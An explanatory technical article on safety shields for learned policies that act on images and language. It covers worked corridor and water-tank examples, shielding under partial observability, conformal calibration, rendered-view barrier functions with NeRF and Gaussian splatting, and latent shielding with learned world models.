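# Safety shields that predict outcomes for policies acting on images and language

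## What a shield does and why it has to predict

A shield sits between a learned policy and the machine or program that the policy controls. The policy, usually a neural network, turns what the system observes into an action, such as a steering angle, a movement of a robot arm, or a chatbot's next sentence. The shield checks each action the policy proposes and lets it through if it judges the action safe. Otherwise it substitutes another action, usually from a backup policy, which is a simpler rule, such as "brake", designed only to keep the system safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term to reinforcement learning, the training of policies by trial and reward. Control engineers call the same device a safety filter, and *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the many existing designs.

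Shields appeal to engineers because the safety argument rests on the shield alone, so nobody has to understand the policy, which can be any neural network. But harm usually comes later than the action that makes it inevitable. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a car driving towards a traffic jam. Accelerating doesn't cause a collision at that moment, but a few seconds later braking can no longer prevent one. A shield that waits until danger is visible therefore acts too late.

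### A corridor that ends at a wall

For example, a vehicle drives toward a wall at the end of a straight corridor divided into cells. Its state, meaning the full situation that determines what happens next, consists of its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step, and the number of free cells between it and the wall. At each step the policy can lower the speed by one (brake), keep it the same (hold), or raise it by one (accelerate). The vehicle then moves forward by its new speed and hits the wall if it has fewer free cells than that.

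The failure set contains the states in which harm has already happened, which here means the vehicle is in the wall. The calculation works backwards from this set. The first round finds three states from which every action, including braking, causes a crash on the next step. A vehicle that brakes at speed 3 still moves two cells, so it crashes if it has 0 or 1 free cells. A vehicle that brakes at speed 2 still moves one cell, so it crashes if it has 0 free cells. The second round looks for states from which every action leads to a crash or to one of those three states, and finds only speed 3 with 2 free cells. Braking there leaves the vehicle at speed 2 with 0 free cells, which is one of the three. A third round finds no new states. At speed 3 with 3 free cells, the vehicle can slow to 2, then to 1, and stop right at the wall.

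The four lost states and the failure set together form the unsafe set, the states from which no action can avoid failure any more. The shield forbids every action that leads into it, which comes down to a speed limit that depends on the distance:

| Free cells ahead | Speeds at which the vehicle is already lost | Highest speed the shield allows after the next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 3 | 0 |
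| 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | none | 2 |
| 6 or more | none | 3 |

Suppose the vehicle has 5 free cells ahead of it and is moving at speed 2, and the policy proposes to accelerate. The vehicle would then be at speed 3 with 2 free cells left, and a check of only the next step would find no collision. But the vehicle would hit the wall within two more steps, however hard it braked. The shield therefore forbids accelerating and allows the other two actions.

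A cruder rule, such as "never go faster than 1, and brake once no free cell is left", would also prevent every crash for a vehicle that starts from rest, but it would block many harmless actions. A shield's conservatism is the share of safe actions that it wrongly blocks, and a shield that is too conservative is useless in practice. Many designs store the result of the backward computation as a safety value, a number for each state that is negative where failure is unavoidable. Others use a control barrier function and limit how much it can change per step, which keeps the system out of the failure set.

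### Shields from a known model

Alshiekh and colleagues automated the backward computation. Their method needs a safety rule and a coarse finite model of what can follow from each action. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the level always stays below 100". A program combines the rule and the model into a game in which the environment makes the worst move the model permits. It then computes the states from which the controller can stay safe forever. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states.

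Their running example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The finished shield forbids opening the valve above level 93, for the same reason as in the corridor. Three seconds at 2 litres a second, with nothing flowing out, add 6 litres, so a valve that opens at 94 can bring the tank to 100 before it is allowed to close.

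Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the shield with an approximate model of which action is unsafe in which situation. The shield also has to know the current situation, as their test on the Atari game Seaquest shows. The player steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. The policy received only the pixels of the screen, but the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the game simulator's internal state. A robot in a kitchen has no such state to read. In the test, the shielded submarine never broke the rules, and its score did not suffer.

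### When the state is hidden

In a middle case between full knowledge and raw pixels, the readings narrow down the state but don't fully determine it. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built a shield for this case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. The shield keeps a list of all the states the system could be in, given the actions and readings so far. After each step, it works out which states could have followed from those on the list and removes any that the new reading rules out. It allows an action only if, for every list that could result, there is still a way to act that is certain to avoid failure.

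If a range sensor in the corridor cannot tell 5 free cells from 6, the shield has to allow for both. At speed 2, accelerating is safe with 6 free cells but fatal with 5, so the shield forbids it.

The method needs to know which transitions can occur, but not how probable they are. Carr and colleagues tested it on six small grid-world tasks. In 5,000 training episodes, an unshielded learner broke the safety rule in 3,153 on average, while a shielded learner never broke it. They also gave some learners the list of possible states without the shield. The list helped these learners learn but did not make them safe, since it summarises the past and does not predict what will happen next.

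One weakness of a list is that it treats a state with probability one half the same as a state with probability one in ten thousand. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) shows the effect on TaxiNet, a benchmark in which a neural network estimates from camera images how far an aircraft has strayed from the runway's centreline. Because the network makes errors, the list includes positions that need conflicting corrections. No action is safe for all of them, so the shield of Carr and colleagues blocks nearly every run from the first step.

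Scarbro and Mangal therefore work with probabilities. From labelled data they estimate how often the network reports each position when the aircraft is really at another, and they put a confidence interval around each rate. Their shield admits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every combination of rates inside the intervals. They work through a case with two states. Say an action is safe in state 1 only, and the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A reading arrives that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The least favourable combination gives state 1 a probability of

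(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54,

and the most favourable gives about 0.87. With a threshold of 0.6 the shield refuses the action.

This is better than blocking everything, but at the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5% of the 20-step TaxiNet runs still failed, and another 21.5% got stuck because the shield had blocked every action. The formal guarantee also weakens quickly over a run because the per-step probabilities multiply. At the strictest threshold tested, 0.95 per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%. TaxiNet has only 16 states, and the full method needed too much computation to run on benchmarks with 82 and 344 states.

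Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relax the other assumption, that the transition probabilities are known. They estimate these probabilities from samples and build a shield whose safety guarantee holds, at a stated confidence, for the worst case among the probabilities that fit the data. Both methods still need a finite list of situations.

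### Simulating ahead instead of tabulating

Computing the lost states in advance becomes infeasible even for states much smaller than an image, because the work can grow exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed checking only the state that the system is about to enter. At each step, the shield simulates the proposed action, then the backup policy for up to a fixed number of steps. If the backup policy reaches a condition it can hold safely forever, such as a standstill, without a failure on the way, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it runs the backup policy immediately.

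In the earlier example, the vehicle has 5 free cells and speed 2. The simulated acceleration puts it at speed 3 with 2 free cells, and simulated braking from there ends in the wall. So the shield brakes now, which leaves the vehicle at speed 1 with 4 free cells. At the next step the shield checks again, and the policy may well regain control. If the backup works from the starting state, safety follows by induction, because the system only enters states from which the simulation has shown that the backup works. The shield therefore always has a working backup when a proposal fails the check.

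How much the shield allows depends on the backup. If braking cannot save the vehicle but swerving could, a shield whose backup only brakes will treat the state as unrecoverable. In the extreme case, which Bastani mentions, a backup that can only keep a resting robot at rest produces a shield that never lets the robot move.

Among later versions, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) handles random disturbances, and *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for a way back to safety that disrupts the task as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) extends the idea to dynamics learned from data, but still assumes a ready-made backup controller and a set of states within which that controller can keep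 the system. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that model-predictive shields need a representation of the safe states for planning. Bastani also assumes known, deterministic dynamics and accurate perception.

### What changes with images and text

If a camera replaces the vehicle's two numbers, the input becomes much larger. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256 to the power 49,152 possible images, a number with more than 118,000 digits. Most are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody has a formula that picks out the rest, and no program can work backwards from the failure set through so many images.

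An image is an observation, which gives the policy only part of the state. A single photograph of the corridor shows how far away the wall is but not how fast the vehicle is moving, so the same picture can belong to a safe state or to one in which the vehicle can no longer avoid the wall. Images are also harder to predict. Simple arithmetic gives the vehicle's next position, but no equation gives the next image, which depends on the light, on textures and on whatever comes round the corner.

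Text poses similar problems. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The chatbot's reply is its action. Advice to put a bowl in the microwave leads to harm only if the child picks a metal one. A safe reply would tell the child to use a microwave-safe bowl. To distinguish the two replies, a shield has to predict how a person will act on each one and recognise "metal in the microwave" as a failure, even though nobody can list all such failures in advance.

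A shield for policies like these needs four things:

1. a prediction of what follows from the proposed action;
2. a judgment of whether the predicted outcome is harmful or makes harm unavoidable;
3. a measure of how far to trust the prediction;
4. a safe alternative action.

In the corridor example, each of these parts was simple. Arithmetic made the prediction and was never wrong, an action was judged by whether it led to hitting the wall, and braking was the alternative. Descriptions of conventional shields tend to leave out trust in the prediction. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), for example, lists a safety monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for when to intervene. A learned predictor can be wrong, so a shield that uses one needs to treat trust as a separate part.

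The prediction comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. It learns from recordings of what a system observed, what it did and what it observed next. Some world models produce the next image. Others use an encoder, a neural network that compresses an observation into a list of numbers called a latent, and predict the next latent from the current one and the action. Predicting latents takes less computation than producing images, but the compression may discard details that safety depends on. For a chatbot, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a language model's numerical encoding of the conversation so far as the latent.

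The policies that shields check now include vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output robot motions. When a VLA policy proposes an action chunk, a short sequence of actions given all at once, the shield has to predict the result of the whole sequence.

The judgment can come from people. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot's runs and stop each one when it became unsafe. A few dozen of these stopping points, used as examples of failure, were enough to build a warning system. One such system was for a quadcopter that steers by camera through a gate.

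Whether a world model's forecast can be trusted matters most when the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The model will still produce a forecast, which may look normal. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to switch to a fallback that uses only the measurements that remain reliable when an anomaly signal shows that the usual state estimate has become unreliable. For instance, a drone whose camera images have become unreliable might land using its altimeter. No backup policy offers protection if it relies on the faulty estimate.

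### Where to set the threshold

Judgment and trust are usually numbers, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the shield steps in. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using examples held out from training, so that an error rate stays below a chosen level.

Suppose the shield gives every situation a danger score, with higher scores meaning more danger, and the designers have 99 held-out hazards, which are situations that ended in harm. They are willing to miss 5% of hazards, so they set the threshold at the fifth smallest of the 99 scores, and the shield raises the alarm at that score or above. A new hazard brings the total to 100 scores. If it resembles the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The shield misses it only if its score falls below the threshold, which means it ranks among the lowest five, and the chance of that is 5%. Feldman and colleagues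 state the general rule that, if there are no ties, a new score falls at or below the k-th smallest of N old ones with probability k/(N + 1).

Under this rule, designers need at least 19 hazards to meet a 5% miss rate without an alarm that always sounds. With exactly 19, the threshold is the smallest score, since 1/20 is 5%. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) found that about 30 were enough in practice. The 5% is an average over possible sets of hazards. Across sets of 99, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points.

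The method would catch 95% of hazards even if the danger score were unrelated to danger, but it would also raise the alarm in 95% of harmless situations. A bad score causes false alarms, and each false alarm makes the shield refuse an action. Scarbro and Mangal ran a conformal shield on TaxiNet, and at its lowest-failure setting 12.5% of the runs failed, 85.5% got stuck, and 2% finished safely. With a good score, false alarms can be rare. Luo and colleagues report false alarm rates below 1% in many of their driving and grasping tests.

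The method requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones. Specifically, they must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old hazards together with the new one does not change the probability of the sequence. Even when this condition holds, misses may cluster. Luo and colleagues note that clustering hardly matters to a single driver, who will rarely meet more than one serious hazard, but matters more to a company with a large fleet, where many alarms could fail together.

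A shield can also undermine the condition by intervening. If the held-out hazards come from runs of the unshielded policy, the shield's interventions lead the system to other states, where the hazards may look different. Scarbro and Mangal raise this objection to conformal methods for any change in how the system acts between data collection and use. Designers can respond by collecting a new set after each change, which is practical because a few dozen examples are enough. But to get each example they have to let the system fail, preferably in simulation.

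## Rendering the next camera view from a 3D scene model

The most direct way to predict the result of an action is to render the image the camera would capture afterwards. *Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions* (Tong, Dawson and Fan, 2022) describes a shield that does this for a robot moving through a room, where failure means a collision. The robot's camera records both colour and depth, which is the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

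### A barrier function for camera images

The shield uses a control barrier function, which here measures the margin left before failure, and each action may use up only part of that margin. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) shows that a suitable function guarantees safety for any sufficiently smooth controller that respects this limit. A function is suitable only if every state has at least one action that respects the limit. With a suitable function, the shield needs to look only one step ahead, because the limit on each step also protects later steps.

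Tong and colleagues use a version for systems that act in discrete steps:

h(o(f(x, u))) ≤ α · h(o(x))

Here x is the current state, u is the action and f(x, u) is the next state. The function o maps a state to the camera image at that state, and α is a rate constant between 0 and 1. The barrier h is the required clearance minus the smallest depth in the image. It is negative in safe situations, so it has the opposite sign to a safety value.

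The condition limits how much an action can reduce the spare clearance, which is the smallest depth minus the required clearance. With α = 0.5, an action must leave at least half of the current spare clearance, so the robot can keep approaching a wall only by moving more and more slowly.

The right-hand side needs only the current image, but the left-hand side needs an image from a place the robot has not reached yet, so engineers had seldom used barrier functions directly on camera images. They could define the barrier on the robot's position instead, but that barrier stops being valid when someone moves a chair, whereas an image still shows how far away the chair is.

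### How a neural radiance field draws a view

Tong and colleagues get the missing image from a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that stores a single scene. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density, which indicates how likely a ray is to end at that point. To draw a pixel, a program follows a ray from the camera through the pixel and queries the network at points along the way. It blends the colours, giving most weight to the points where the ray probably ends. The same ray also gives the pixel's depth. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match the real ones, and it can then draw the scene from positions where no camera has been.

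A moving robot cannot wait while a network learns each room from scratch. The shield therefore uses NICE-SLAM, an existing system that starts from pretrained networks and keeps adjusting them as new images arrive. NICE-SLAM also estimates the camera's pose, meaning its position and direction. One control step then goes as follows:

1. The newest image updates the scene network and the pose estimate.
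2. A motion model computes the pose that the proposed action would lead to.
3. The scene network renders the colour and depth image from that pose.
4. The shield tests the barrier condition on the current and the rendered image.
5. If the condition holds, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the shield draws other actions at random near the proposed one and tests them in the same way.

Suppose the required clearance is 0.1 m, as in the paper's main experiment, and the nearest thing in the current image is a wall 0.26 m away. The spare clearance is 0.16 m, so an action has to leave at least 0.08 m. The policy proposes to drive forward at 1 m/s, which is 10 cm in a control step of a tenth of a second. The rendered images might give these results:

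| Action | Smallest depth in the rendered image | Spare clearance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm forward (proposed) | 0.16 m | 0.06 m | refused |
| 7 cm forward and 5 cm left | 0.15 m | 0.05 m | refused |
| 6 cm forward | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | allowed |
| 2 cm forward | 0.24 m | 0.14 m | allowed |

The second action would stay far enough from the wall, but it would bring into view a shelf that the current image doesn't show. The scene network has stored the shelf from earlier images. The shield picks the third action because it is the allowed action closest to the proposal.

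### The test in a simulated room

The experiment took place in a digital copy of a real room. The robot started about 2.5 m from a wall and received a constant command to drive straight at it. Tong and colleagues ran each test five times. When the commands set the robot's speed directly, the shield did not intervene until the robot was within 0.25 m of the wall, and then brought it to a smooth stop.

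This is about what the condition predicts. At 1 m/s the robot loses 0.1 m per step, which is more than half of the spare clearance once the wall is closer than 0.3 m. The same arithmetic gives a limit of 0.5 m for α = 0.75 and about 0.23 m for α = 0.25. Smaller values of α also led to later and harsher braking in the experiments. When Tong and colleagues varied the required clearance between 0.1 and 0.9 m, the robot's minimum distance to the wall closely matched the required value.

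Tong and colleagues compared the shield with NeRF-Navigation, an earlier planner that searches for a whole trajectory through a radiance field. The planner took more than 80 seconds per decision because each search queries the network more than a thousand times. The shield took 0.01 seconds to approve a safe action and 0.095 seconds to check a batch of ten alternatives, just fast enough for ten decisions a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The planner also began to interfere when the robot was more than 1 m from the wall, but still let the robot hit it. Tong and colleagues point out that the two systems have different goals, so the running times are better evidence about one-step checks than about the quality of the planner.

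They suspected that the planner failed because it treats the network's density as a sign of danger. They tested this with a version of their own shield that used density at the robot's position instead of rendered depth. With two of three thresholds, the robot drove into the wall without any intervention, and with the third, the shield found no action it could allow. A map showed that the density peaked at the edges of the room but was not particularly high along the walls. A scene model can therefore produce convincing images even when its density poorly indicates where the solid surfaces are.

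The test covers one room and one kind of danger, a flat wall straight ahead. It shows that the mechanism works and is fast enough, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail in a cluttered home.

### Why one rendered step is enough, and when it isn't

Three simplifications make the prediction feasible. The robot's motion is known, so the shield can calculate the next pose. The scene doesn't move, so the shield only has to predict how it looks from that pose. The shield predicts only one step ahead, so errors have little time to build up.

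Predicting a single step ahead is enough for a robot that can stop at once, because standing still always satisfies the condition. Robots with momentum are harder to protect, so for robots that accept acceleration commands, Tong and colleagues add the speed, multiplied by a constant, to the barrier. With their constant of 1, which they chose by trial, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s must keep an extra 0.5 m of clearance. This extra clearance grows in proportion to speed, but stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A robot that can slow down by 1 m/s every second needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s, but the rule reserves only 3.1 m. The shield has no backup policy for such cases. It keeps drawing alternatives at random and has time to check about ten per step.

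The static scene is the more serious restriction. When the shield renders the next view, it moves the camera but leaves everything else where it was. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s comes 15 cm closer during the step, which is more than the required clearance, but the rendered image doesn't show it. The image also can't show a curtain giving way or a cup tipping over when the robot touches it. The barrier treats all contact as failure, so it would stop a robot arm from grasping anything. Tong and colleagues also don't account for errors in the scene model or obstacles in the camera's blind spot. They suggest adding cameras for the blind spots, but each one adds another image to render.

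V-CBF, short for vision-based control barrier function, also works from a colour and depth camera but doesn't render the next view. Yang and Sibai (2024) explain in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* that V-CBF assumes a model that divides the image into safe and unsafe regions. A generative network estimates how this divided image changes with the robot's position, and combining that estimate with the robot's known motion gives the barrier's rate of change. Raja (2023), in *Vision-based Cost Maps for Safe Autonomous Navigation*, tried the method in a driving simulator and on an industrial mobile robot.

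*OGM-CBF* (2024), by Raja, Prágr and colleagues, compares V-CBF, which Raja helped to develop, with a shield that keeps a map of every obstacle the camera has seen. A simulated car with a 60-degree forward camera drove past obstacles from 19 starting positions. V-CBF avoided a collision in 10 of the 19 runs, and in only 7 when the obstacles stood closer together. Typically, the car steered away from one obstacle and hit another that had just left the picture. The shield with the map avoided every collision in both layouts. When the researchers limited the map to the current view, that shield succeeded in 16 runs in the first layout and 7 in the tighter one, so memory accounted for its entire advantage over V-CBF in the tighter layout. A radiance field also stores what the camera saw earlier, but Tong and colleagues' barrier uses only what appears in the rendered view.

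### From rendered views to measured distances

Since 2023, Gaussian splatting has largely replaced radiance fields in this line of work. It represents a scene as hundreds of thousands of ellipsoids, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. A program can draw the ellipsoids quickly, and can also calculate the robot's distance to each one without drawing anything. *SAFER-Splat* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) bases its barrier function on these distances, so its shield does not predict an image.

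In simulation, Chen and colleagues' shield ran more than ten times faster than the radiance-field shield, which came much too close to obstacles in some runs and failed completely in one scene. However, they measured safety against a detailed splat map, the kind their own shield uses, and this probably favours it. Their flights with a real drone are better evidence. The drone built its map in the air while a pilot repeatedly tried to crash it into obstacles. The shield ran 15 times a second and prevented every collision, and the drone entered the safety margin only briefly, by 1 to 4 mm.

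*Splat-CBF* (Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee, 2026) is faster still. It combines all the ellipsoids into one constraint, which cuts the average computation from 64 milliseconds per step to about 1. Both its shield and that of Chen and colleagues kept clear of obstacles in 99.5% of 400 simulated runs. *Splat-CBF* still renders future views, but uses them to decide where the camera should look next. The most useful places to look are those where the map has the least information, and the calculated distances are also least reliable there.

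The robot's own motion is also less certain than these shields assume. In *Perception-Integrated Safety Critical Control via Analytic Collision Cone Barrier Functions*, Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2025) designed a barrier that reacts when a robot heads towards an obstacle, even from a distance. Their next paper, *FastBridge* (2026), examines the common assumption that a drone reaches any commanded acceleration at once. The error from this assumption was small below 1 m/s but grew rapidly with speed, so they model the drone's full dynamics and add a backup policy that brakes to a hover. A real drone made four flights through a scene of 87,356 ellipsoids without a collision, although it got its position from an external motion-capture system. The predicted backup manoeuvre lost its safety certificate in 2.8% of the control steps, partly because commands took about 80 milliseconds to arrive.

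Errors in the estimated camera pose cause a similar problem, because a view rendered from the wrong place may leave out a hazard. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on every pixel over a range of camera poses. A shield could test the worst case within those bounds instead of a single image.

Moving people remain difficult. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) presents a camera-based shield for scenes with people walking, and compares it with the shields of Tong and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. In the tests, the simulator gave both older shields the person's true position, which a robot in a real building would not have.

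Rendered views can also help judge whether a policy's next image will resemble its training data. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) renders the view from a pose the robot might move to, encodes it with the policy's own image encoder, and measures how far the result is from the images in the training demonstrations. An unfamiliar view gets a low score even if no obstacle is in the way.

*TAIL-Safe* (2026) partly handles scenes that change. It builds a splat model of the robot's workspace in about 20 minutes, then updates the position of each tracked object ten times a second. Both the policy and the safety score receive images rendered from this model. The model reproduces only how things look, while contact, friction and inertia come from running the real robot, so it can show where a cup is now but cannot predict that the cup will tip over when the gripper pushes it.

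## Simulating short futures in a learned model: Atari games and control tasks

A 3D scene model can show what a room looks like from a new position, but not how the things in it will move. To foresee that an enemy will approach or that a car will stop too late, a shield needs a model of the dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. Engineers used to write such models by hand. From 2021 on, researchers replaced them, first with the simulator in which the policy operates and then with a world model learned from experience. They worked with video games and simulated vehicles, where failures do no damage.

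### Looking ahead in the game itself

The complete state of an Atari 2600 game fits into 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, but the rules that change it are hard to extract from the game's program. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a shield that runs the program itself. Before each move, the shield simulates the game from the current state for a fixed number of steps, following the policy's choices. If they break no safety rule in those steps, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise it tries other sequences of actions until it finds a safe one. If there is none, the policy keeps control.

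The test used 43 safety rules written for about 30 games. Some are easy to obey, such as not overheating the gun in Assault, and some are nearly impossible, such as bowling a strike with every throw. All seven trained agents broke 24 of the rules, and only 4 rules held for every agent. A shield with a horizon of five steps stopped the violations that result from very recent actions. For example, the player can keep the gun in Assault from overheating by stopping fire one frame earlier. But one of the two shielded agents still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run.

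Looking further ahead quickly requires too much computation. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 18^5, or about 1.9 million, five-step sequences to check, and each further step multiplies this by 18. Some mistakes take much longer than five steps to show. In Bowling, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins. The method also needs an exact simulator while the policy is running, and no such simulator exists for a real kitchen.

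### How Dreamer's world model works

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which replaces the simulator with a learned model. The method builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from its own experience and trains its policy on futures simulated in that model.

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model. Its latent has two parts, a memory h, which summarises the past, and a description z of the present moment. Three neural networks work together at every time step t:

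1. The memory network computes the new memory from the previous latent and the last action: h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1)).
2. The encoder takes this memory and the new image and returns a probability distribution over z(t).
3. The transition network also returns a distribution over z(t), but from the memory alone, without the image.

Training brings the transition network's distribution close to the encoder's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Other networks reconstruct the image and the reward from the latent, so the latent has to retain the information they need.

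After training, the model can simulate futures without camera images. It draws a z from the transition network, the policy picks an action, and the memory network updates h. Each repetition of this cycle adds one step to the simulated future. Because z is drawn at random, repeated runs give different futures, and how often an outcome appears reflects the probability the model assigns to it.

The memory also helps in the corridor example, where a single picture shows the distance to the wall but not the speed. Because h depends on earlier pictures and actions, the latent can contain the speed too. In He and colleagues' image-based task, the latent has 230 numbers, compared with 12,288 in the image.

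### Latent shielding

He and colleagues added a network to the world model that labels each latent safe or unsafe. After every training step, the environment reports whether the agent has broken the safety rule, and the network learns from these reports. The shield then simulates futures that begin with the proposed action and continue with the policy's choices, plus a little noise. It counts the futures that contain at least one unsafe latent. With 20 futures and a threshold of 0.15, four such futures are enough to reject the action. The shield then tests other actions until one looks safe, or picks one at random if none does.

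An untrained labelling network may label everything unsafe, and the shield would then block the exploration that could correct the network. He and colleagues therefore left the shield off at first. In the image-based task, they switched it on for every third episode after the tenth, every second episode after the twentieth, and every episode after the thirtieth.

That task is a grid world in which the agent has to reach targets without entering red squares. In the other task, a car has to stop as close as possible to the edge of a cliff, and its controls sometimes stick, so that the previous action repeats. The car's policy receives its distance and speed as two numbers, so only the grid world tests prediction from images. The table gives the average number of violations per test episode, with the reward in brackets:

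| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Shield with exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed layout | 2.25 (13,148) | 0.30 (15,067) | 0 (12,468) |
| Grid world, generated layouts | 33.7 (6,825) | 4.50 (8,084) | 0 (1,938) |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 (10.76) | 0 (8.57) | 0 (10.50) |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 (6.63) | 0.18 (8.10) | 0.22 (7.10) |

In the grid world, the latent shield removed about 87% of the violations, and the agent still collected more reward. Rewards in the cliff task vary too much between runs to rank the methods. Some of the benefit may come from a penalty that the shielded agent received in training whenever it broke the rule or the shield intervened.

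The gains during training were smaller. On generated layouts, the agent with the latent shield entered red squares 14,018 times, compared with 15,309 times without a shield. He and colleagues call these violations a necessary sacrifice, because the model has to observe violations before it can predict them. The agent with the exact simulator never entered a red square, and they suspect that this made its world model worse at predicting what happens there.

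The horizon was also short, at two steps in the grid world and six at the cliff. Two steps would not be enough in the corridor, because accelerating from speed 2 with 5 free cells ahead leads to a crash on the third step.

### Estimating the probability of a violation

Goodall and Belardinelli developed the idea further in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) and *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their shield allows an action only if the probability of breaking a safety rule within the next 30 steps is at most 10%. It estimates this probability from 512 simulated futures. Because the estimate may be off, they subtract a margin of 9 percentage points from the 10% limit, so the shield rejects an action if more than 5 of the 512 futures (about 1%) break a rule.

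When the shield rejects an action, a backup policy takes over. In the corridor, the backup was to brake, but nobody can write such a rule for most Atari games. Goodall and Belardinelli instead train the backup policy in the same world model as the main policy. The backup learns only to keep the predicted penalty for violations low, regardless of the score. Early in training, it is as unreliable as everything else the agent has learned.

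Errors add up in long simulations, since each predicted step builds on the previous one. The shield therefore simulates only 15 steps, then uses a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the policy's subsequent safety cost from the last simulated latent. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the benefit with a robot in a grid world, where a conveyor belt leads into a vat of acid. A robot that looks only two squares ahead steps onto the belt and cannot get off. A critic can learn to predict a high safety cost for the belt itself, so the simulation does not have to reach the acid.

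The penalty for a violation is 10 points, reduced by 0.3% for every step of delay, so a violation on the 30th step counts for 10 × 0.997^29, or about 9.2 points. The shield adds the predicted penalties along the simulated steps to the critic's estimate at the end. If the total is 9.2 or more, the shield treats the simulated future as a violation.

But the critic estimates an average, so if half of the possible continuations end in a violation, its estimate is about 5 and the shield counts the future as safe. Goodall and Belardinelli also train two critics and use the lower estimate, which makes the shield less conservative but more likely to miss a danger beyond the 15th step.

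### How many futures are enough

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far a share in a random sample is likely to be from the true probability. To estimate a probability with an error of at most ε, and with confidence 1 − δ, the shield needs at least this many futures:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, this gives ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 184.4, so 185 futures are enough. Halving the permitted error to 0.05 raises the number to 738. The required number of futures doesn't depend on the size of the image or how many states are possible, which makes sampling attractive for policies that act on images.

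However, the formula only covers sampling error. If the world model wrongly predicts that the brakes always work, all 185 simulated futures will end safely, and simulating more won't reveal the error. The first of the two 2023 papers proves the bound only for futures drawn from the true dynamics and leaves errors in the learned model to future work. The second adds a condition on the model. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as positions and motor forces.

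The 2024 guarantee requires that, in every state, the KL divergence between the true distribution of next states and the model's distribution is at most ε²/(2n²), where n is the number of steps in the horizon. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of that size changes the probability of any event by at most ε/(2n) per step, or ε/2 over n steps. This leaves only half of the permitted error ε for sampling, which raises the number of futures needed from 185 to 738.

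For an error of 0.1 over 30 steps, the divergence must be at most 0.01/1,800, or about 0.0000056. The model's probability for any event on the next step can then be wrong by no more than about 0.17 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and say it may hold only once the agent has sufficiently explored the entire state space. They add that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough.

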